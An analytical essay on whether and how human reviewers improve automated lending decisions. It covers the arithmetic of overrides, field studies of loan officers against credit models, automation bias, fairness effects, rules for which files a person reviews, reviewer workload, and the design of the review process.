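Suppose a bank's system gets 5% of 10,000 applications wrong, and its reviewers correct 30% of the wrong recommendations but wrongly overturn 1% of the right ones. They fix 150 of the 500 errors and add 95 new ones, leaving 445. If they overturn 2% of the right ones instead, they add 190 errors, leaving 540, which is more than without review. They break even when they overturn about 1.6% of the right recommendations. This rate is ec / (1 − e), where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. It is this low because there are nineteen right recommendations for every wrong one.

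| Wrong recommendations (e) | Wrong ones corrected (c) | Right ones spoiled (s) | Errors removed | Errors added | Net effect per 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 55 fewer |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 150 | 190 | 40 more |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 10 | 190 | 180 more |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 69 more |
| 20% | 30% | 1% | 600 | 80 | 520 fewer |

In the third row, reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often. Such reviewers make decisions worse whenever the system is right more than half the time. The last two rows show that the same reviewers can make decisions worse where the system is very accurate and better where it often fails, which is a reason to review selected files instead of all of them.

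If the only choice is whether to approve or refuse, review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first row, 150 of 245 overrides (61%) are right, compared with 150 of 340 (44%) in the second. The second group overrides more often and does worse, so a high override rate is not evidence of good review. A rate near zero does suggest that reviewers are correcting very little.

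The rates also affect one another. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, uses a formal model to show how people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a very good system can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one. This is one way automation bias can arise. If a lender improves its model, e and c may both fall.

Review also costs money. At six minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 files takes 1,000 hours. In the first row, review reduces the bank's total errors by 55, which works out to about 18 hours of review for each error avoided.

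#### Errors that cost different amounts

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a lender loses far more by making a loan that defaults than by refusing a good one. Suppose every override in the first row turns a refusal into an approval, a good loan earns the bank $500 and a bad one costs it $5,000. The 150 right overrides earn $75,000 and the 95 wrong ones lose $475,000. The overrides reduce the number of errors and give 150 people loans they should have had, but they leave the bank $400,000 worse off. A bank would reach opposite conclusions about these reviewers depending on whether it judged them only by profit or only by the number of errors.

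The rates are also hard to measure. If a reviewer approves an applicant the system would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the applicant repays, but it can't learn this about someone the reviewer refuses and the system would have approved. Even a default doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, since a lender that accepts borrowers with a 5% risk of default expects one in twenty to default. A bank therefore has to decide what "wrong" means before it can estimate e. It could count recommendations based on false data, or ones that a careful second look at the full facts would reverse.

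### What happened in real lending

To find out what a reviewer adds, a lender should compare the system alone with the system plus the reviewer. Chen and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They studied a Chinese company that lends to small business owners and began using a fully automated model in 2021. A cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company brought in loan officers in mid-2023. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

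The researchers compared the profit on each of about 18,500 loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. On average, the officers' changes cost the company 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and the officers increased profit on 52% of the loans, but some very bad decisions outweighed the gains.

I would not read the average as a verdict on the officers, because the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

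For 61% of these loans, the model's recommendation was not to lend. The main estimate for those loans uses the terms the model proposed in case the company lent anyway. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used the company's average interest rate instead. But they also had to assume that borrowers would have repaid the same share of a smaller or more expensive loan. Because the sample contains only approved loans, it can't show whether officers were right to refuse anyone.

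The differences between loans are more useful. Officers added more when their notes showed information the model lacked. When they noted support from the borrower's family, their contribution was higher by about 0.9% of the amount lent. They did worse with borrowers from their own home town, when they were behind their colleagues in approvals, and in the last working hour on Fridays. Complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation than either incentives or the extra information. These are correlations, because neither fatigue nor knowledge of the borrower was randomly assigned.

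#### More discretion for lenders

An older experiment, reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; journal version 2020), did use random assignment. It studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them received scores and recommended credit limits from the same machine-learning platform, but a random half also got a slider to adjust each customer's limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

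Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among lenders with the slider. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Where lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. Their orders also rose more overall, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

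This shows that discretion can help, but the experiment did not compare human review with full automation, because lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too. The experiment was also short and covered interest-free trade credit rather than bank loans.

When several lenders with the slider dealt with the same customer in the same month, their adjustments varied widely, which supports the objection that reviewers are inconsistent. The standard deviation was more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign that the lenders were using private information. That may be right for suppliers with separate relationships with a customer, but the same spread would be a problem among reviewers at one bank who all read the same file.

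#### Underwriters against an automated system

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with full automation at a large US car lender, which randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

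Part of the gap seems to come from incentives. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers, and its underwriters competed with other lenders for each deal. Just below that threshold, underwriters approved riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the automated system's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, according to an earlier presentation by Jansen and colleagues.

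People and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex ones. This counts against the common view that software should handle the easy files and people the difficult ones. It is still consistent with the slider experiment, because files can be difficult for different reasons. The outcome of a loan to a borrower with a low credit score and high debts is hard to predict, and people are often bad at such predictions. A private company with little public information is hard to assess because facts are missing, and a person may be able to supply them.

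The car-loan study measures the effect of replacing underwriters, so it can't show how well they would have corrected the system's recommendations. The lender measured success by profit, and the system charged an interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher, so the result was not good for everyone.

#### When the model is out of date

The strongest evidence that people can check errors across a whole model comes from the pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied US car lenders that automated more decisions above certain credit scores. It compared borrowers just above those thresholds with similar borrowers just below, who were more likely to get a human underwriter. In normal times, it found no significant difference in defaults. After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans underwritten by people.

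Human underwriters had become more cautious and made smaller, shorter loans, while the automated systems kept relying on data from before the shock. Khoei suggests that the underwriters also anticipated layoffs and discounted credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Her comparison of fully automated lenders with lenders that also used human underwriters gave a similar result, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

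Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting shifted more loan decisions to people during the crisis, but only modestly, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring was slow. A bank that wants to rely on human judgment in a crisis has to have enough experienced underwriters beforehand, which is different from having someone check every automated recommendation in an ordinary month.

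#### A few good corrections

The most encouraging result comes from *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan evaluation. Tian Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected it, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

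Successful corrections tended to come when the factors behind the recommendation seemed inconsistent with one another. Evaluators who could see those factors didn't disagree with the model much more often, but they were right more often when they did. In the formula, c can rise and s can fall while the override rate barely changes. Lu says evaluators and the model together did better than either alone, reducing wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. So review can improve decisions even when the model is good, if reviewers have something specific to look for.

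### People and AI across many tasks

The results from lending fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Most of those experiments used traditional AI, which is closer to a scorecard than to an agent that drafts a memorandum.

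In October 2026 the same researchers published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

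Both comparisons can mislead a bank. A vendor might advertise that its tool improves credit officers' decisions, which is likely true but doesn't show that the officers improve on the tool's own decisions. The comparison with the better performer slightly exaggerates the loss from combining the person and the AI, because picking the better of two measured averages favours whichever benefited from chance. And if the person is the better performer, a loss means that the AI made the person's decisions worse.

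The average also hides large differences between experiments. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work than when they didn't, though the studies may have differed in other ways too. AI agents did the searching and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. I

ndependent audits could therefore change the estimates, although it is reassuring that the conventional 2024 review found the same pattern.

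*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but more information about the patient did. Similarly, a recent payslip may help a credit reviewer more than a second look at the score.

### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

An automated credit system can learn discriminatory patterns from past lending, and people often see human review as the remedy. In the most direct test of this, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants.

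The professionals were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, according to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove the influence of people's own prejudices. An earlier summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Both summaries can be right if participants rarely followed either AI. Either way, they did not override the biased recommendations more often than the fair ones. If reviewers at a bank behave like this, making the model fairer will probably do more good than adding reviewers to a biased one.

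In other experiments, published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers without professional experience to predict whether borrowers would repay and how criminal defendants would behave before trial. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists the three standards they proposed: people should predict better with the algorithm than without it, know when to rely on it, and use it the same way regardless of someone's race or gender. The participants consistently met only the first.

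Online workers are not loan officers, and they tend to benefit less from AI than other study participants, according to the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The Commission's experiment is therefore the better guide for banks, although its participants were still deciding test cases.

It can be hard to tell from one decision what went wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system puts a yellow flag on uncertain predictions. If the system wrongly rates an applicant as risky and the loan officer agrees, the model's bias passes into the decision despite the flag. If the system rates her as safe and the officer refuses her anyway, he may have information that the system lacks, or he may be prejudiced. The override looks the same in both cases unless he records a reason that someone can check.

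Other evidence suggests that human review can reduce gender bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who could pick candidates from AI recommendations and then search for more themselves. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' picks from them scored 0.791, and searches without AI scored 0.813. The recruiters removed much of the system's bias but not all of it. In lending, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that evaluators at an Asian microloan company showed less gender bias when they had both a lot of information and explanations from the machine.

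These studies involved different systems and tasks, so one study's results don't negate another's. They do show that having a reviewer doesn't prove a process is fair. Reviewers can narrow a gap in outcomes between groups, leave it unchanged or widen it, so a lender has to compare each group's outcomes before and after review.

### Who answers for the decision

A bank that finds its reviewers add as many errors as they remove might still keep them, because an applicant who is refused a home loan may deserve a hearing and a person who must justify the result. The bank cannot use error rates to settle whether this is reason enough to keep them. But if review makes decisions less accurate, other applicants will be wrongly refused or given loans they can't afford, and the bank should say openly that it accepts this.

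The bank may be able to avoid that trade-off by giving applicants a hearing when they object to a refusal, without having someone read every file beforehand. Applicants can then supply missing facts, and the bank doesn't have to review thousands of decisions that nobody disputes. But some people who should object won't, perhaps because they don't know they can or because the notice gave the wrong reason.

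Recording a reviewer's name is also not enough to make that person answerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions: the system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who could not have known that a credit limit was missing does not meet the second condition for the resulting error. If the bank blames him, the fault stays in the data and the next reviewer will approve the same mistake.

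Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He wants institutions to show evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it. Green writes about government, but the same objection applies to a bank that defends a poor model by pointing to its reviewers.

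In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier decisions. They benefited because the advice was good. If a person's involvement has the same effect on refused borrowers, they may be less likely to contest a bad decision.

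The objection is weaker when the reviewer has facts, time and authority, and the bank can show that his overrides are usually right. Even then, he shouldn't answer for everything. Lu told ASU News that accountability rests with the whole decision-making system. That is correct about the causes of errors, but it could leave an applicant with nobody to hold responsible. A bank can avoid this by naming who answers for the data, the cutoff and the review. At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, a large screen in the loan officers' meeting room showed how many approvals each had made. If an officer there approved a bad loan late on a Friday, he should answer for it, but the managers who put up the screen should also answer for the pressure he was under.

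## Deciding which applications a person reviews

The pressure on reviewers depends largely on how many applications the bank sends them. A bank can send every application to a person, or select some by a rule and let the system finalise the rest. Every selection rule keeps some errors from reaching reviewers, and which ones depends on the rule.

For a lender with many applications, a mix of methods probably works best. People review all decisions of the kinds that can do the most harm, plus any file with missing or unusual data. Applicants can object to the other decisions, and a reviewer checks a small random sample of all decisions.

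### Five rules and the errors they miss

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year. Its system recommends approving 60,000 and refusing 40,000. The referral band contains 10,000 of these applications, half on each side of the cutoff. A review takes 20 minutes, each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reading files, and 5% of refused applicants object.

| Who gets a review | Files a year | Hours | Reviewers | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
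|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 33,300 | 22 | Wrong refusals, approvals and prices | None by design, though hurried reviewers may overlook many |
| Everyone the system would refuse | 40,000 | 13,300 | 9 | Wrong refusals | Unaffordable loans, wrong prices |
| Only the referral band | 10,000 | 3,300 | 2 | Close calls in both directions | Errors that push a score out of the band |
| Only applicants who object | 2,000 | 670 | Under 1 | Errors the applicant notices and disputes | Unaffordable loans, errors nobody disputes |
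| A random 1% | 1,000 | 330 | Under 1 | Common faults of any kind | Rare faults, and single errors in the other 99% |

Reviewing only refusals misses people who are approved for loans they can't afford. Commonwealth Bank of Australia made thousands of such loans because of a programming error in its calculator for checking whether applicants could afford an overdraft. The calculator replaced some applicants' declared housing costs with $0 and their living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes far too low. Between July 2011 and September 2015, the bank approved 9,577 people it would otherwise have declined and gave another 1,152 too high a limit, according to ASIC's *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties* (2016), a notice from the Australian financial regulator. Some of these customers had declared expenses greater than their income. A reviewer who saw only refusals would not have seen any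 of these applications, and people seldom contest an approval.

A random sample could have exposed the fault. Commonwealth Bank (2016) said the fault affected about 11,000 customers, fewer than 2% of those with personal overdrafts. If 2% of files contain a fault, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The reviewer would still have to compare the expenses on the form with those in the calculation. A sample is much worse at finding rare faults. If one file in 10,000 is wrong, even a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Finding a fault in the sample helps other customers only if the bank searches the remaining files for it.

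#### What a referral band assumes

*Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* offers a way to set the band mathematically. Let r be the applicant's score, c the cutoff and d the distance from the cutoff to either edge of the band. Let y be +1 for someone who would repay and −1 for someone who would not. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) chooses c and d to minimise

Pr{y(r − c) ≤ −d}

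while holding the share of automatic decisions at a chosen level, θ. The expression is the probability that a score lies on the wrong side of the cutoff by at least d, so that the system makes a wrong decision by itself. At the invented bank, c is 200, d is 20 and θ is 90%. A wider band leaves the system fewer chances to be wrong but gives people more files. The calculation leaves out whatever mistakes people then make with those files.

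A band works well when scores near the cutoff are the doubtful ones, but badly when the data are wrong, because a large error can put a score below the band. Suppose an applicant should score 215, but her credit report has the missing-limit error described earlier. If the error lowers her score by 10 points, to 205, a person reads her file. If it lowers her score by 40 points, to 175, the system refuses her automatically.

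Some systems select files by the model's uncertainty instead of by distance from the cutoff. *Unequal Uncertainty* measures uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when the model gives a borrower a 50% chance of default. That suits the paper's hypothetical model, which predicts whichever outcome is more likely and so has its cutoff at 50%. But a real lender might refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 8%. Its highest-entropy files would belong to applicants it would clearly refuse, and applicants near the 8% cutoff would rank lower.

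#### Refusals that nobody can check against the outcome

None of the five rules shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, a problem that *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) also describes in fraud detection. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, tried to check refusals by running 264 rejected applicants through a scorecard built from approved ones. None came out as low risk, which the study takes as a sign that the rejections weren't arbitrary. This is weak evidence because the lender's past choices determined which borrowers were used to build the scorecard, and nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. To find out, a lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

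Selection rules can similarly miss some types of error. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns which cases to refer to experts but gets human feedback only on the cases it refers. A bank that adjusts its selection rule in the same way may keep sending reviewers the types of error they already find. Reviewing a random sample of the other applications guards against this.

### Sorting decisions by harm, reversibility, novelty and data quality

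The bank can also sort decisions by how much damage a mistake would do and how likely the system is to make one. The damage depends on the harm done and how easily it can be reversed, two factors that also count towards the OCC's tiers. A mistake is more likely when the data is poor or the case has little in common with those the model learned from.

A mortgage refusal does a lot of harm and may be impossible to undo. If the bank corrects a mistaken refusal three weeks later, somebody else may already have bought the house. A person should review the refusal before it goes out, even if the applicant's score is far below the cutoff.

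A small cut to a card limit usually does less harm, and the bank can restore the limit the next day, so it makes little sense for a person to spend 20 minutes reviewing each one. But the bank may make thousands of cuts at once, and a cut may lower a customer's score with other lenders by raising her utilisation. If she owes $900 and her limit falls from $3,000 to $1,500, her utilisation rises from 30% to 60%. A person should therefore check the rule and a sample of the affected accounts before the bank makes the cuts, and customers should be able to object afterwards.

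A corporate facility is an agreed amount that a company can draw on over time. The sums are large, the terms are often negotiated, and the model may have been trained on few similar companies. Approvals need at least as much attention as refusals, because a bank can reconsider a refusal more easily than it can recover money the company has spent. A credit officer will need far more than 20 minutes for the review. Size alone is a poor guide to how long it will take, since a small company with an unusual ownership structure may need a slower review than a large, familiar one, although Deutsche Bank's technology chief told Reuters that smaller companies get quicker decisions because their structures are less complicated.

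Letting any one of these concerns trigger a review is safer than adding them into a single score. With a single score, low harm could offset a missing credit report, and the system would then finalise the decision without the report.

#### How US government-insured mortgages combine the rules

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a mortgage insurer within the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), combines several of these triggers. Its scoring system returns either "Accept", which means that the FHA will normally insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, or "Refer", which means that an underwriter must assess it. The system cannot reject an application, and under HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* rules, a lender may neither accept nor deny a loan solely on the system's assessment.

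The system also returns "Refer" if the applicant has no traditional credit report or the report is insufficient, according to a copy of HUD's handbook text in ACES IQ's *II.A.4.b. Credit Requirements (TOTAL)* (2015).

For three years, HUD also required underwriters to review some accepted loans. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required lenders to downgrade "Accept" to "Refer" when a borrower had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. LexBlog reports that HUD withdrew the requirement in August 2016 and later said the FHA had been insuring a growing number of high-risk loans since then. The timing doesn't prove that the change caused the growth, because the mix of applicants may have changed too. But a rule that requires review only of refusals would have missed all of these loans.

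#### Who ends up in the slower queue

Rules based on data quality or uncertainty can treat groups differently without mentioning them. Applicants from groups that lenders used to exclude often have short or incomplete credit histories, so the model's predictions about them are less certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers a system that withholds uncertain predictions and leaves the loan officer to decide unaided. These applicants would wait longer and depend more on which officer they got, even if they were as creditworthy as applicants who went through quickly. The paper argues that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It favors showing the officer the prediction with a warning, but leaves open whether this would improve officers' decisions.

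Referring an applicant with little credit history to a human reviewer is better than refusing them automatically for that reason. A bank should compare how often it refers each group of applicants, how long each group waits, and how often each group is finally approved. If one group waits two weeks longer, adding reviewers or making it quicker to supply missing documents may help more than removing the rule that triggers referral.

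### What happens when the files double

Suppose the invented bank reviews all refusals and every application in the referral band. Half of the applications in the band are already counted as refusals, so the total is 45,000 files. Reviewing them takes 15,000 hours and needs ten reviewers, compared with 22 to review every application.

Those numbers depend heavily on each review taking 20 minutes. Loan officers at the Chinese lender described earlier spent about 30 minutes on the interview alone. At 30 minutes a file, the bank would need 15 reviewers instead of 10.

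If the cases double to 90,000 and the bank hires nobody, the same 15,000 hours leave 10 minutes for each file. The written procedure hasn't changed and every file still carries a reviewer's name, but the reviewer may no longer have time to call the employer or ask for a payslip. He may be able to do little more than reread the information the system has already processed.

The bank could keep the 20-minute reviews and let files wait, but US lenders have only 30 days to tell an applicant their decision. It could also hire ten more people, which takes time, or send fewer files to review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the burden of referring one more case as varying with the experts' workload. An extra file adds little burden when reviewers are idle, but it delays every file behind it when they have a backlog.

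A bank has a reason to narrow the band of scores it sends to reviewers in busy months, but then an applicant with 185 points would get a reviewer in March and an automatic refusal in November. A bank that does this should decide beforehand which applications to drop from review first, and never drop those where a mistake would do the most harm.

Matching applications to particular reviewers can also make better use of the staff available. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that a method that looks only for the most accurate decision-maker would give every case to the best analyst, when that person should get the cases others are most likely to get wrong. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that estimates each person's chance of error and assigns cases to minimise the total cost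 of mistakes within everyone's workload limits. It cut that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. The test used nine simulated fraud analysts, so real loan officers, who get tired and learn from one another, might produce different results.

### Whether every consequential decision needs a person

Supporters of universal review can point to Commonwealth Bank. A selection rule reflects what its designers expect to go wrong, and for four years nobody there seems to have expected a calculator to ignore people's rent. A random sample might have revealed that fault, but it offers little protection to a borrower whose file contains a one-off mistake. Universal review also treats applicants alike, because a person looks at every application. Some bankers also want a person to be responsible for the decision. Todd Wilcox, HSBC's chief executive in Egypt, said at a forum covered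 by EnterpriseAM that if a bank failed, it would be hard to defend this to its depositors by pointing to an AI model's judgement.

The case for selective review is that reviewers have limited attention. The invented bank's ten reviewers can spend nine minutes on each file if they see every application, or 20 minutes if they see only 45,000. If those 45,000 files contain 70% of the system's errors, and careful reviewers correct 30% of those errors, they correct 21% of all errors. Hurried reviewers who see every file would have to correct more than 21% of all errors to do better, leaving aside any correct recommendations that either group wrongly changes.

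The choice therefore depends on how well the bank can predict where the errors are, and on how much worse reviewers get when they have less time. None of the lending experiments described earlier varied the time reviewers had, so a bank has to measure its effect itself. If errors are spread evenly, the 45,000 files contain 45% of them, and careful review corrects 13.5% of the total, while spending nine minutes on every file might well correct more.

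Cursory review of every application can also make a poor model seem legitimate, as Green warned. The case for reviewing every application is much stronger for mortgages and large corporate facilities, where there are fewer applications and each mistake matters more. A bank can review each of those carefully without committing to do the same for every credit card limit.

### Lenders that let the system decide

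Some lenders no longer have a person approve each loan, and others plan to stop. Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology company, expects to let AI agents make underwriting decisions soon without any human approval, EnterpriseAM reports. In 2025, the president of Bank of the Philippine Islands hoped to use agents for "some of the loan approvals" (Chan, 2025, *BPI eyes agentic AI for lending*).

An executive at the software company Finastra told Arabian Business, in *‘Agentic AI’ takes over credit sanctions role*, that Liv., the digital bank of Emirates NBD in Dubai, grants personal loans of up to 200,000 dirhams (about $54,000) in under three seconds with "zero human touch". She calls the system an AI agent, but her description would also fit an ordinary scoring model connected to software that pays out the money.

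Upstart (2026), which runs a US lending marketplace for banks and credit unions, says that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention "by Upstart". The figure covers loans made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person reviewed. The marketplace produced 574,089 loans in the third quarter of 2026. Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would have taken about 191,000 hours, the work of some 510 full-time reviewers for the quarter.

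Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial autónoma acelera la aprobación de créditos en los bancos* (2026) reports that McKinsey recommends a more cautious division, in which routine credit can be almost fully automated but people stay involved in cases that are complex or raise regulatory problems.

The main argument for removing the approval step is cost. EnterpriseAM cites a World Bank Group note which found that deciding personal and small-business loans by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on them. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each application, each review costs $20. A lender that expects to earn $30 on a small loan can't afford that, especially if it refuses half of its applications and so spends $40 on review for every loan it makes. Mandatory review would probably mean fewer small loans, and people with little credit history might lose access to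 them altogether.

The argument is weaker for larger loans. Upstart's loans averaged about $7,100 in that quarter, and its fee revenue came to roughly $630 per loan. It could afford a $20 review of each application unless very few applications led to loans, though the reviews would slow the process down. The cost of reviewing every small-loan application also doesn't justify reviewing none, because a random 1% sample at $20 a file would cost an average of 20 cents per application.

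## Designing a review that can change the outcome

A $20 review is wasted if the reviewer glances at the system's recommendation, sees nothing odd and agrees. To change an outcome, the reviewer has to notice something the system missed and be able to act on it without much trouble. The screen layout affects what reviewers notice, and the bank's rules on authority, time and pay affect what they do about it.

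In a sensible procedure, the reviewer reads the source documents without seeing the score and writes down a provisional view. He then sees the recommendation and its known weaknesses, makes a decision, and gives a written reason whether or not he agrees with the recommendation. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on people who aren't loan officers, and the results are mixed enough that a bank should also test its own reviewers.

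### What the reviewer sees, and when

The table splits the invented bank's 20-minute review into steps. The minutes are assumptions.

| Step | Minutes | Alternative | What speaks for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the form, payslip, statements and credit report | 9 | Start with the score and open documents as needed | The reviewer knows where to look; saves 6 minutes |
| Write a provisional view | 3 | Go straight to the recommendation | Nobody gets attached to a first guess; saves 3 minutes |
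| See the recommendation, its factors and its weaknesses | 4 | See the recommendation alone | Fewer warnings to click through; saves 3 minutes |
| Decide and write a reason | 4 | Write a reason only when overriding | Less boilerplate; saves 2 minutes on most files |

With all four alternatives, a typical review would take six minutes, and the bank could handle its 45,000 files with three reviewers instead of ten. The longer procedure has to catch many more errors to justify the seven extra reviewers.

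The best argument for starting with the score is that a reviewer who knows the card balances lowered it can go straight to the card statements. But he may then read everything else as support for a refusal. It also matters that he reads the original documents, not just the figures the software took from them. If the screen shows 90% utilisation because a credit limit is missing, a reviewer who relies on the screen will base his supposedly independent view on the same false number the model used.

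If the reviewer bases a provisional view on that number, it will match the recommendation, and the review will probably end there. In the experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants almost always kept their original answer when the AI agreed with it.

### How much a prior judgement helps

Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors 30 diagnosis problems and lay people 30 science questions. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. The AI was simulated and was right about 71% of the time in the doctors' version.

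Doctors who had already committed to their own diagnosis still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Making a judgement first therefore doesn't always stop people from trusting an AI too much or too little.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that specialists in a pathology experiment also moved towards the AI's assessment, on average by about half the distance from their own. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. The size of this shift isn't an error rate, since specialists should move towards good advice.

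The effect of the prior judgement itself is harder to determine, because an experiment in which every group answers alone first can't show what would have happened without that step. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which used the same two-stage design for loan applications, describes the design as widely adopted.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews work on "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for instance by making people commit to their own answer before they see it. In one-off decisions, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, three such interventions failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Judging that risk is more like lending than answering a science question is, because the file can't determine the answer. Committing to an answer first probably helps reviewers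 catch factual errors more than it helps them predict who will default.

A reviewer's confidence can also affect whether they change their mind. In a small puzzle experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident participants were less likely to switch, even after controlling for whether the AI was right, so confidence can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. The reviewer's provisional view should state the fact it rests on ("contract ends in two months"), so that they can later check that fact instead of relying on how sure they felt.

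#### Forced pauses

Srinivasan and Thomason also made some participants wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, whenever their trust was above eight out of ten. These participants accepted wrong answers to the science questions less often. Showing an "AI is thinking" message before the answer when trust was low did not help. A ten-second pause on each of 45,000 files would add only 125 hours of work a year, so it would be easy to try. But each group had only about 30 people, and ten seconds may be too short to affect the review of a loan file, which takes much longer than a two-option question.

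### When explanations increase misplaced trust

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation may make them more likely to accept a wrong one, although banks often assume it helps them catch more mistakes. In a controlled experiment with language models, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

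The doctors' accuracy also fell when the AI gave a supporting explanation every time. Showing participants the same explanations only when their trust was low reduced their rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 15 seconds so that they would read the explanation, and some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

Arguments against the recommendation look more useful to a bank worried about over-reliance. When participants' trust in the AI was high, showing them one or two reasons why it might be wrong reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% and raised their accuracy by 8–20%. The benefit shrank when participants saw such reasons every time, and with an overconfident AI, those whose trust was high did worse than with no reasons. A bank can't easily reserve these arguments for moments of high trust, because the researchers could not estimate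 trust accurately from behaviour alone. But it can show a warning only when something in the file calls for one.

Such a warning has to be specific. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission experiment on hiring and lending in which professionals were told that one AI took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as the fair one. A reviewer can't act on "This model may be biased", but if the warning is "The credit report shows no limit for one card, so the software used the highest balance", he knows to check the card statement.

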